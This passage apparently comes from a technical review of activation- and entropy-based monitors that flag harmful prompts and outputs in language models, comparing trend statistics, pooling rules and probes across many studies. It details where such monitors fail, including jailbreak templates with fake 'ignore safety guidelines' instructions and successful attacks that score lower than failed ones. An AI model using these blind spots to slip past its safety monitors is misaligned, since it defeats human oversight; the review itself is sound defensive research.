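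Tau can also depend on the length of the series. Suppose that in every prompt, harmful or harmless, the first entropy is the highest and the rest are in random order. Tau then averages −0.18 for a series of 11 values and −0.02 for a series of 100. If all the harmful prompts had 11 values and all the harmless ones had 100, tau would have an AUROC of about 0.78, close to the reported averages, even though the model treated both kinds of prompt alike. If the first three entropies were the highest, the AUROC would be about 0.99. The four printed prompts have about 9 to 12 values each, but the paper doesn't report typical lengths for the datasets or control for length, so readers can't tell how much of the separation comes from differences in length.

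Monotonicity is more exposed to length than tau, and the paper defines it in two conflicting ways. An equation in the text defines it as the fraction of steps from one token to the next that go in the harmful direction. The appendix describes it as the upward changes relative to the total variation, which suggests dividing the sum of all rises by the sum of all changes, ignoring sign. The 0.297 for the login-credentials prompt fits the appendix description better. By that definition,

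monotonicity = 1/2 + (last entropy − first entropy)/(2 × total variation).

So monotonicity is not a rank statistic, and it ignores the order of everything between the first and last values. Each token adds to the total variation but not necessarily to the difference between the ends. If the login-credentials prompt had the same overall fall but 100 steps of the same average size instead of about 10, its monotonicity would be 0.48 rather than 0.297. Scores therefore cluster near 0.5 for long prompts but can be far from it for short ones.

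The appendix includes the difference between the last and first entropies as a separate feature. Its AUROC is 0.744 in Llama, 0.671 in Qwen and 0.560 in Gemma. Monotonicity, which on this reading divides the same difference by the total variation, reaches 0.941 in both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 in Gemma. Much of monotonicity's success seems to come from the division, and so perhaps from length, although the division also adjusts for how noisy a prompt's entropy is.

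### The reversal on JailbreakBench

Nikolenko and colleagues also tested the scores with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, the source of the four examples analysed earlier. Tau's mean AUROC dropped to 0.351 in Llama, 0.417 in Qwen and 0.320 in Gemma. The table gives tau's AUROC in Llama for each combination of datasets.

| Harmless set | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
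| UltraChat | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.713 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.816 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.443 | 0.388 | 0.223 |

They attribute the drop to the harmless JailbreakBench prompts resembling harmful ones in subject and phrasing. They think the model therefore processes the two similarly, so the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They call the result a diagnostic rather than a failure, because most harmless prompts in ordinary use are routine requests.

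If the scores of harmless and harmful prompts merely overlapped, the AUROC would fall no lower than 0.5. An AUROC of 0.223 means that a harmless JailbreakBench prompt scores as more harmful than a StrongREJECT prompt 78% of the time. Monotonicity has an even lower AUROC on this pair, 0.090. Something in the harmless JailbreakBench prompts must push their scores past those of harmful requests.

In all three models and against all three harmless sets, tau's AUROC is highest for AdvBench and lowest for StrongREJECT. The datasets therefore seem to fall in an order, with ordinary harmless prompts at one end, JailbreakBench at the other and the harmful sets between them. Prompt length would produce this pattern if JailbreakBench had the shortest prompts and StrongREJECT had longer ones than AdvBench. The datasets are public, so this would be easy to check.

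Reversing the detector's direction would not help, because it would then fail on ordinary traffic. JailbreakBench, where the trend scores fail, is also the study's closest approximation to a controlled comparison, since its harmless prompts are similar in form to the harmful ones.

Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with length, wording, perplexity and hidden-state probes as future work. The study has no probe baseline, so it can't show that an operator who already runs a probe would gain anything from tau. They also don't correct for serial correlation, though applying the same correction to all prompts would leave the AUROC unchanged.

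### Harmfulness scores that rise through the layers

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) track a learned harmfulness score rather than entropy. They take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. For each layer, they use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, relative to the variation within each class. The score is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and that direction, so each prompt has one value between −1 and 1 per layer.

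According to the paper, the scores of harmful prompts start near zero, rise steadily through the middle layers and end above roughly 0.4, while those of harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rises in 83% of the steps between layers for a jailbreak prompt, 79% for a plain harmful request, 58% for a prompt involving social stereotypes and 49% for a harmless prompt.

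Their detector, HERALD, summarises each series by seven numbers:

- the final score and the mean score
- the total rise from first layer to last
- the fraction of steps that rise
- the average curvature
- the first layer at which the score passes a set threshold, and the score there

A neural network with 288 parameters uses these to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset and tested it on eight benchmarks. They report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

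HERALD's average F1 is 86.3 with both Llama and Mistral, 89.3 with OLMo2 and 84.7 with Qwen. These scores are 2.8 to 4.6 points above the better of two simpler detectors on the same activations. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text, averages 87.8, so HERALD beats it only with OLMo2. On WildJailbreak, the best separate classifier scores 96.9, and HERALD again beats it only with OLMo2, scoring 98.4. With the other models, HERALD scores 92.1 to 95.8. According to the paper's text, HERALD scores highest on WildJailbreak with every model, but the paper's table contradicts this.

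Mohammad and Bayazıt say that the shape of the series carries information that its final value lacks. Their ablations, which remove parts of the detector, allow a comparison:

| Input to the detector | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Final and mean scores | 85.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| The same, plus total rise | 85.5 | 85.2 | 88.5 |
| The same, plus fraction of rising steps | 85.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
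| All seven numbers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

The full set of seven measures adds 1.5 to 1.9 points to the final score, but only about one point to the best single layer. The fraction of rising steps, the measure closest to a Mann-Kendall statistic, adds about half a point. Removing the measure of which layer first passes a threshold from the full set causes the largest drop, 0.9 points, but that measure combines level with timing.

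An appendix comparison overstates HERALD's advantage over the best single layer. It reports an average gain of 1.8 points for OLMo2, but the single-layer average covers seven benchmarks and HERALD's covers eight. On the same seven benchmarks, the gain is 1.0 point. The largest gain is 1.9 points on WildJailbreak, which fits the paper's claim that jailbreaks reveal their purpose gradually, but the training data shares a source with that benchmark. On the 412 WildJailbreak prompts that least resemble the training data, HERALD's lead over the best separate classifier shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9.

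Another ablation replaces the learned directions with random ones. F1 drops only to between 77 and 80, not far below the simpler detectors. Random directions have no particular connection with harm, so part of the score may come from incidental differences between the prompts, such as format or length.

### Level against shape in nine models

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, make a larger and more direct comparison, with nine models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. They too read the last token of the prompt at every layer. At each layer they use three methods to measure how far the hidden state lies on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary: distance to the average safe and unsafe prompt, distance to the nearest training prompts, and a linear probe. This gives three series per prompt, and they summarise each series with 13 numbers.

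Seven of the numbers mostly describe level, such as the final distance, the most unsafe distance and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two add up all movement towards the unsafe side. Four describe shape, such as how directly the series moves to its endpoint. Sim and Park then train the same simple classifier on each group.

| Features | AUROC on familiar benchmarks | AUROC on unseen benchmarks |
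|---|---|---|
| Level only | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Movement only | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| All together | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Movement carries information, since 0.900 is far above chance, but the level already contains nearly all of that information. Adding movement to level raised the share of harmful prompts caught at a 5% false-positive rate from 0.298 to 0.304 on the three hardest benchmarks, with each left out of training in turn. Adding shape as well lowered it to 0.291.

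The level group includes one trend feature, the average change per layer, which is the difference between the last and first values divided by the number of steps. So the experiment can't rule out that this feature helps, but it does show that more detailed descriptions of the movement add almost nothing.

HERALD's gain from shape features may be larger than Sim and Park's because its ablation starts with fewer level features. HERALD starts with the final score and the mean, while Sim and Park's level group also includes the most extreme value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A shape feature such as the fraction of rising steps can look useful if it stands in for a missing level feature.

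Using several layers helps. All the features together have an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar benchmarks and 0.898 on unseen ones, compared with 0.941 and 0.842 for the best single-layer probe. When Sim and Park left JailbreakBench out of training, the single-layer probe reached 0.832 on it, and a simple combination of scores from all layers reached 0.937. These figures are for separating JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't exactly match Nikolenko and colleagues' pairs. But they suggest that detectors based on level can handle the kind of harmless prompt that reversed the entropy trends.

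### Signals that peak and then fall

Other studies do not find the steady rise that HERALD relies on. Hoffend (2025), a student writing on the forum LessWrong, compared activations across the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Each of his 300 test cases had a base prompt, a harmful variant and a harmless paraphrase. At each layer, he measured how much further the harmful variant was from the base prompt than the paraphrase was. For ordinary harmful requests, this difference grew until layers 75 to 77, then shrank by 6% to 13% before the output. For 60 jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66, then shrank by 51%.

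The jailbreak result may have little to do with harm. In one of Hoffend's examples, the base prompt asks how to break into a car, and the jailbreak variant makes the same request but adds a fake system instruction to ignore safety guidelines. Hoffend acknowledges that unusual formatting could explain the pattern and that he did not test harmless prompts with the same formatting. He also tested only one model. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, where jailbreak prompts start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

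Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, have stronger evidence because they intervene in the model. They use pairs of prompts that differ in a key word, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a cake. They copy a hidden state from the harmful prompt into the same place in the harmless one and check whether the model refuses the cake request. Apart from the harmful word itself, the token just after it has the strongest effect, in the middle layers. The effect weakens over the following tokens and partly returns at the last one. In one small Llama model, copying states at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the last token.

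This experiment measures what causes a refusal, not a harmfulness score. But if a score changed across the tokens in the same way, its trend would depend on word order. A harmful word near the end of the prompt would make the score rise, while the same word near the beginning, followed by a long harmless passage, could make it fall, even though the maximum would be the same in both cases.

Hu and colleagues built a detector on this finding. It applies small filters, each covering three layers and two to five tokens, and keeps each filter's maximum response across positions. They set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, it detects 85% of prompts from GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters, and all prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that writes fluent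 jailbreaks. A linear probe detects 64% of the GCG prompts and 99% of the AutoDAN prompts.

Two variants of the detector show that, for these attacks, finding the strongest point matters more than describing how the signal moves around it. When the filters cover only one token and one layer, and so can't detect local patterns, the detector still catches 80% of GCG prompts and 98% of AutoDAN prompts. When it averages over positions instead of taking the maximum, it catches 75% of GCG prompts and no AutoDAN prompts.

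### A null hypothesis for layers

The Mann-Kendall test's null hypothesis of random order does not suit layers, since each layer builds on the one below and the score at layer 30 could not have come at layer 2. A steady rise through 32 layers would be overwhelming evidence against random order, but random order was already implausible.

A random walk, in which each layer adds an independent random step to the previous score, is a more realistic picture of a signal with no consistent direction. For a long random walk, the formula for the correlation between the signs of two pairs gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.49, whereas the test uses 0.12 for 32 values. At the 5% level, the test would therefore find a trend in most random walks. A correction based on the effective sample size would not solve this, because a random walk has φ = 1, which makes the factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) infinite.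 The fraction of rising steps works better. It averages one half in a random walk, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over 31 steps, so the 83% that Mohammad and Bayazıt report for jailbreaks would still be unusual.

Even the random walk doesn't account for models separating harmful from harmless prompts better in later layers. Because of this, a score trained separately at each layer tends to grow with depth for any prompt that looks harmful. Mohammad and Bayazıt's formal argument that harmful scores rise assumes that the separation between the classes never shrinks from one layer to the next. Suppose the score at layer l is cₗh plus noise, where h is how harmful the prompt looks and cₗ is the same for all prompts and grows with depth. On average, the final score is then c_Lh and the total rise is (c_L − c₁)h, where L is the last layer. Both are proportional to h, so the rise contains no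 new information about the prompt, although it may average out some noise.

Comparing prompts with one another avoids the problem. An operator can compute S for, say, 999 harmless prompts and count how many score at least as high as the new prompt. Adding one to that count and dividing by 1,000 gives a valid p-value if the new prompt is harmless and comes from the same traffic as the others, even if the layers depend strongly on each other. The same procedure works for the final score or the maximum, so it gives the trend statistic no advantage over them.

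## Raw scores and trajectory features tested on generated text

A monitor of generated text may have to reduce thousands of token scores to one decision, preferably before the text is finished. Most published work on this step concerns better ways to pool the scores into one overall level. A few studies also describe how the scores change over the course of the text. None of these studies uses a rank statistic, but their results come closest to testing trends on generated text.

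### How monitors pool token scores

Let zₜ be a probe's raw output at token t, before its conversion to a probability, in a text of T tokens. The common rules for a finished text are:

- last token: z_T
- mean: (1/T) Σ zₜ
- maximum: the largest zₜ
- softmax: Σ wₜzₜ, where the weights add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(zₜ)
- attention: Σ wₜzₜ, where a second learned function computes the weights from the activations

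Softmax pooling gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so it acts as a softened maximum. With attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

Two production designs also work while the text is still arriving. Constitutional Classifiers++, the Anthropic system whose probe adds roughly 1% extra computation, takes the mean of the last 16 raw scores,

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16,

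and then smooths these means exponentially:

ẑₜ = γz̄ₜ + (1 − γ)ẑₜ₋₁.

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini compute an attention-weighted mean within each window of fixed length and keep the highest one:

max over t of (Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ), summed over the tokens i in the window that ends at t.

Three versions of a hypothetical 200-token text show how the rules differ. In each version, most tokens have raw scores of about 0, with a little random noise. In the first, a single token in the middle scores 8, perhaps because it names a pathogen in a biology lesson. In the other two, 40 tokens in a row score 2, either at the end or in the middle.

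| Statistic | One token at 8 | Last 40 tokens at 2 | Middle 40 tokens at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Softmax | 7.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Highest 16-token mean | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, smoothed with γ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Mann-Kendall Z, on average | near 0 | 6.8 | 0 |

The maximum and the softmax rank the isolated token far above the harmful passage. The Mann-Kendall test correctly ignores the isolated token and easily detects the passage at the end, but it misses the same passage in the middle. A 16-token mean detects the passage in both places and mostly ignores the isolated token. Resistance to spikes is therefore a weak reason to use a rank test, because a short moving average also resists them and its result doesn't depend on where the harm occurs.

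### Requiring several windows to agree

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, Xuanli He and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, propose a training method to reduce false alarms from isolated spikes in a probe's scores. Such spikes can occur when a sensitive biological or chemical term appears in a harmless exchange. During training, an exchange's score is the mean of its eight highest averages over 16-token windows. A second term discourages spikes in harmless exchanges by penalising variation among their high-scoring windows.

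They report that this raises the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. That figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the baseline rate were 60%, a relative increase would raise it to 81%, and a percentage-point increase would raise it to 96%.

Their ablation on chemical-weapons data is easier to interpret. It uses log-space AUROC, the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives more weight to low false-positive rates. The team rebuilt the two production designs on small open models, so the figures do not describe the deployed systems.

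| Training rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention windows (Gemini design) | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| 16-token means (Constitutional Classifiers++ design) | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest 16-token means | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| The same, with the variance penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

The full method scores 1.7 to 2.8 points higher than the 16-token design. With Llama, the standard deviation of the new rule's scores across runs is 2.8 points without the penalty and 2.6 with it, so the gain there is somewhat uncertain. The choice of activations matters more. On chemical data, reading the output of the models' feed-forward blocks instead of the usual residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, adds 6.6 to 12 points.

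Agreement between windows is also a doubtful explanation for why the method works. Each token belongs to 16 overlapping 16-token windows, so the eight highest windows can all contain the same spike. For the isolated token in the invented text, the mean of the eight highest windows is 0.5, the same as the single highest window, so only the averaging within each window dilutes the spike. The gain may instead come from training, perhaps because the rule spreads each update over more of the text. A rule that required separate pieces of evidence would have to choose windows that do not overlap.

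On Llama, the finished probe has 262,000 parameters, while a fine-tuned classifier adds about 90 million. The probe nearly matches the classifier in log-space AUROC on biological data (82.2 against 82.4) and beats it on chemical data (76.3 against 66.4), but does worse on general high-stakes conversations (66.5 against 74.0). He and colleagues concede that it still gives false alarms in long professional discussions full of technical terms. These discussions produce sustained high scores rather than spikes. A trend test would not flag such a discussion if it were equally technical throughout, but would flag one that started with small talk and gradually became more technical.

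### Last-token and pooled probes on reasoning traces

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested pooling and trajectory features on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their monitor reads the activations during the prompt and the reasoning trace and predicts whether the final answer will be harmful, as labeled by a separate model, WildGuard. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the trace looks safe but the answer is harmful, so reading the trace as text is not always enough.

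The first experiment compares pooling rules on the test set of WildGuardMix, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts, using seven models and four kinds of training data. Probes that read only the last token lose in all 28 comparisons. Their AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 72.0, compared with 91.3 for probes that average over tokens and 92.5 for probes that take a maximum.

Comparing the last-token probe with the averaging probe isolates the effect of pooling better, because both use the same type of classifier. The max-pooled probe is a different and larger neural network, so its lead over averaging may have nothing to do with pooling. The gap also depends on the training data. When the team trains the probes on each model's own reasoning and answers, the last-token probe's average score rises to 85.5 and the max-pooled probe's to 96.0. Part of the last-token probe's weakness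 therefore comes from training it at the end of a different kind of text, such as a fixed template around a labelled conversation.

The published version also corrects an error that matters for anyone who stores scores in a low-precision format. In the submitted version, average pooling scored near chance. The classifier subtracts two numbers in the thousands that differ by only about 1, and the sign of the difference decides the prediction. In bfloat16, adjacent numbers of that size are roughly 8 to 16 apart, so rounding destroyed the difference. A rank test on the rounded scores would have done no better. Chrabąszcz and colleagues now use 32-bit numbers.

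Max pooling works well here but fails in *Before the Last Token*, where taking the maximum over a prompt flags 100% of jailbreaks but also 100% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. That probe trains only on the final token of each prompt and then scores every position, so nothing in its training discourages high scores in the middle of harmless prompts. The probe here also takes the maximum during training, which teaches it to keep peak scores low on harmless text. A trend test uses the scores at every position, so it also needs a probe whose training covers every position.

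### What the trajectory features add

To obtain a series, Chrabąszcz and colleagues update the maximum at every token. A small network φ turns the activations hᵢ at each token into 256 numbers. The probe keeps the highest value of each number so far and takes a weighted sum:

uₜ = max over i ≤ t of φ(hᵢ), and sₜ = w·uₜ + b.

It does this at several layers and combines the results into a probability. The values in uₜ cannot decrease, but some weights in w are negative, so the score can rise or fall.

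A Mann-Kendall test would suit this series poorly. If one of the 256 numbers varied independently from token to token, it would reach about seven new maxima in a trace of 600 tokens, with only 0.7 of them on average in the second half. The score therefore changes mostly early in the trace and then tends to level off, whatever the text is about. Unpooled scores avoid this but are very noisy. The last-token probe's reading changes by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

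The team describes each series with 55 features, including the mean, maximum and last value, the slope of a fitted line, the largest fall from a peak, the lag-1 autocorrelation and the share of tokens above certain levels. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses these features to predict whether the answer will be harmful. The baseline, called the "static" probe, is the last value of the same series.

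The researchers trained probes on four safety datasets and tested each on all four, with seven models, which gives 112 settings.

| Static probe's AUROC | Settings | Average gain | Settings that improve | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | +21.7 | 34 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | +6.8 | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| 80 or above | 49 | 0.0 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory features help a great deal when the static probe is poor but, on average, don't help when it is good. Sorting the settings by static score makes this contrast look sharper, since a low score leaves more room to improve. An operator also can't tell which row applies without labelled cases, which could instead be used to train a better probe. But a method that greatly improves a failing probe and does little harm elsewhere could still be useful as a safeguard against unfamiliar traffic.

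### Shape, or a second classifier?

The 21.7 points can't be credited to the shape of the series alone, because the random forest has better labels than the static probe as well as more features. The static probe learns from the labels of existing datasets, which mark whether the content of a conversation is harmful. The random forest then learns from the monitored model's own behaviour, on up to about 86,000 labelled traces.

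On WildGuardMix, the published figures make it possible to separate the two roughly, because the team also trained static probes directly on the models' behaviour. The averages over the seven models are:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Static probe, trained on dataset labels in templates | 91.8 |
| Static probe, trained on the model's own behaviour | 96.0 |
| Random forest on trajectory features of the template-trained probe | 96.4 |

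Better labels alone account for 4.2 of the 4.6 points. The behaviour-trained static probe does better on the Llama model (97.1 against 94.8), but the trajectory features do better on the larger Gemma model (96.1 against 93.4). Within a familiar dataset, then, there is little sign that the shape of the trajectory matters once the labels are right.

The evidence for trajectories is stronger on unfamiliar data. When the team tests WildGuardMix probes on another dataset, Aegis, the static probe averages 65.9 and the random forest averages 81.6. Much of this gain comes from the two Gemma models, whose static scores of 30.7 and 46.2 are below chance. With the random forest, their scores are 80.2 and 83.5.

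Reversing the smaller Gemma model's score would by itself raise its result from 30.7 to 69.3. But a classifier given only the final score would not have learned to reverse it, because it was trained on WildGuardMix data, where the score needs no reversal. Something else in the series must have helped. It could have been the shape of the series or levels such as the mean and maximum score during the prompt, since the 55 features include both.

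The feature rankings also favour level. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature moves the classifier's prediction. For harmfulness, the most important features describe where the series ends, such as its last value and the ratio of the last value to the maximum. A low ratio means that the score has fallen from a peak, so the ratio contains some information about change, but only from two points. SHAP values divide credit somewhat arbitrarily among correlated features, so a slope could lose credit to the last value.

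Other ablations leave the question open. A convolutional network applied directly to the series gives gains similar to those of the hand-made features, and so does catch22, a public library of 22 general-purpose time-series features. The choice of features is evidently not critical, but both alternatives also use a second classifier trained on the same behaviour labels.

One control would be to shuffle the reasoning tokens' vectors φ(hᵢ) before taking the running maximum. This would change the path to the final score but not the score itself, because a maximum does not depend on order. If a random forest trained and tested on the shuffled series were less accurate, the drop would measure what the order of the reasoning contributes. A second control would train the forest on the final score alone, to measure the effect of the labels.

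Two further results suggest that the course of the reasoning has limited value for predicting harm. The trajectory classifier reaches an AUROC of 90.6 with only the first 5% of the trace, typically about 30 tokens, compared with 94.4 with the full trace. Most of the information is therefore available almost as soon as the model has read the prompt. The classifier also shows no clear benefit in the hardest cases, where the trace looks safe but the answer is harmful. At a 5% false-positive rate, it catches 42.1% of 508 such cases and the static probe catches 38.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

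### Other detectors that follow a trajectory

Several other detectors use a series of activations without testing it for a trend. Their results are hard to compare because each uses different data, but we can check whether each detector depends on token order.

*Before the Last Token* uses hidden Markov models, and applies them to prompts rather than generated text. Such a model assumes that the text moves between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain activations. The study compresses the activations to 64 dimensions, fits one two-state model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, and scores a new prompt by

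s = (1/T)[log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)].

Here each z is a compressed activation. The method detects 97.0% to 98.1% of jailbreaks in three models, compared with 63.6% to 86.9% for the final-token probe. It also lowers false positives on XSTest from 23.0–36.0% to 6.0–15.0%.

These improvements are large, but they may have little to do with token order. The score depends on order only through the probabilities of moving between states, and with two states per model this dependence may be weak. Most of the score could come from summing how harmful each token looks, which amounts to taking a mean over the prompt. The evaluation sets also contain no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the method may partly detect the templates.

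*AERIC* (2026) monitors responses for harm that the wording does not make explicit, such as bad advice in a supportive tone. At each token it adds up three scores from small linear probes:

gₜ = fₜ − αcₜ + βrₜ.

The first, fₜ, estimates whether harmful content is about to begin. The second, cₜ, checks for signs of safe and supportive continuation, and the third, rₜ, measures how far the activations have drifted from the prompt in an unsafe direction. The monitor then smooths gₜ exponentially with a weight of 0.3. With Qwen3-8B, it reaches an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that checks text as it arrives, reaches 0.683 and 0.822.

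The drift term resembles a trend feature because it compares the current state with an earlier one. It adds about 1.5 points of AUROC on each dataset. The term for safe continuation adds 15.6 points on harmful advice, so a second kind of evidence at the same token helps much more there than a comparison with the start. These AUROC figures use only AERIC's final smoothed score. With a smoothing weight of 0.3, the last ten tokens account for 97% of that score, so AERIC too depends mainly on the end of the series.

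AERIC also reports that reading activations the model has already computed adds 2.3% to response time. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds 79%, and two larger text classifiers that check the growing response every eight tokens add 159% and 217%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, come closest to observing a rising trend. They find that the hidden states of tokens generated during jailbreaks progressively approach high-risk regions. Their detector computes a risk level in a sliding window, and if the level stays above a threshold, a second component judges the meaning of the text. The detector doesn't measure the rise itself. It stops 95% of jailbreak attempts on average across 12 attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1.5% and a delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token. The second component contributes to those figures, so they don't show how well monitoring the activations alone would work.

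Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier tokens forward and can in principle learn any pattern over time. At each token it estimates a hazard qₜ, and the cumulative risk is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

TRACE has a higher streaming F1 than Kelp in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On Qwen3-8B's responses to WildGuard prompts, for example, TRACE has an F1 of 0.837 and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, compared with 0.803 and 7.5% for Kelp.

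Like a running maximum, the cumulative risk can't fall, so it is unsuitable for a trend test. It also grows with length, so at a constant hazard of 0.001 per token, it passes the threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens. This may be why most of TRACE's false positives on S-Eval, one of its two datasets, occur among the longest fifth of responses, although most of Kelp's do too. A trend test on the hazards themselves would avoid the accumulation, but the published comparisons don't include one.

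### When the score measures the wrong thing

All these methods assume that the underlying score measures something relevant to harm in the output. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that a score can separate harmful from harmless prompts well and still rank successful jailbreaks in the wrong order.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak template. Before each answer, a classifier computed a harmfulness score from the model's attention patterns. Without the templates, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.936. With them, the AUROC fell to 0.803, and the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers rose from 5% to 27%.

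Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeed. The score tends to rank these below the failures, with an AUROC of 0.220. A filter that flags about 5% of harmless prompts blocks 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. That is still more successful attacks than blocking 5% of requests at random would stop, but the model would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway.

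A plausible explanation is that a safety-trained model refuses requests it detects as harmful, so the attacks that succeed are those whose harm it detects least, and these also get low scores. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar but do not claim to have found the cause. The reversal also appears without a template (AUROC 0.128), although only five plain requests succeeded. With stronger attacks and other models, results range from a clear reversal to chance.

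The internal signals contain the missing information. A classifier trained on the same attention features, but with the outcome as the label, reaches 0.930 on the wrapped prompts and 0.875 on an unseen kind of template. The original score fails because it was trained to predict something other than the outcome, and calculating its trend would not change this.

Ranking the prompts by the difference between their plain and wrapped scores did not help in this experiment either. The AUROC for the attacks that succeeded only after wrapping was 0.421, not far from chance. The difference measures change between two versions of a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about trends within one text.

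The reversed scores that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found for the Gemma models on Aegis may have a similar cause. Their running maximum retains evidence of harm from the prompt, even if the model then refuses. A refused harmful request could therefore end with a higher score than a more ambiguous request that the model answers harmfully.

This is also the best case for a trend statistic on generated text. In the average trajectories that Chrabąszcz and colleagues show, the harmfulness score drops after the prompt when the answer will be safe. Tau would be strongly negative for such a refusal and closer to zero for a harmful request that the model answers. But tau would not distinguish the answered request from a harmless one, whose scores are low and flat. A monitor would first need the level of the scores to pick out harmful requests, and could then use the trend to identify refusals. The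 ratio of the last score to the maximum might identify them just as well.

### Probes that react to wording

A probe can also learn how harmful prompts are usually phrased instead of what they ask for. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of prompts and got at least 98% accuracy on test prompts from the same datasets. The same probes detected only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. Simple word counts did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that the harmful and harmless prompts in those datasets differ in vocabulary.

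Their next experiment replaces the harmful part of each request but keeps the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classify only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions and label the rest malicious. When GPT-4o rephrases the harmless requests, accuracy recovers to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flag 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

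Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn patterns of instruction and trigger words rather than harmfulness. The rewriting experiment supports this well. The near-zero detection rates on new datasets are weaker evidence because they depend on a fixed threshold. If all the scores in a new dataset are lower, a probe can miss every harmful prompt and still rank the harmful prompts above the harmless ones. Luo and colleagues found this to a lesser degree when they tested their score on a new source of prompts. Its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, and its F1 at the old threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold on labelled prompts raised the F1 to 0.664.

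A trend statistic would handle the threshold problem well if the shift is uniform. If a formal style lowers every raw score in a text by the same amount, for example, S and tau do not change, so a threshold on either keeps its meaning. None of these studies tested this advantage over raw scores. For the same reason, a trend statistic can't detect differences in level, as described earlier, so a monitor can't fully combine resistance to uniform shifts with sensitivity to level.

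Wording that affects only part of a text is more troublesome. A single trigger word barely changes S in a long response, but a shift in style can produce a trend. If a probe reacts to instructional phrasing, and a harmless response opens with an explanation and ends with a list of steps, a trend test will detect a real rise in the scores that has nothing to do with harm.

A raw mean has a related weakness, because it rises with the number of instructional passages. The trend statistic also depends on where those passages occur. Many answers put background first and instructions later, so harmless recipes, repair guides and laboratory protocols could show upward trends. Comparing pairs of harmful and harmless responses with the same layout would show how often this happens. If tau were about as high for the harmless response in each pair, the probe would be tracking layout.

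## Trend against final value in detecting reasoning errors

Two studies from 2026, an original and a preregistered reproduction, compare the shape of a signal with its level. They appear to be the only replicated comparison of this kind, but they try to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems rather than harmful text. Their signal, entropy, is also computed from answers the model samples rather than from its activations, so it isn't an internal signal in the sense used so far.

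### Entropy after each reasoning step

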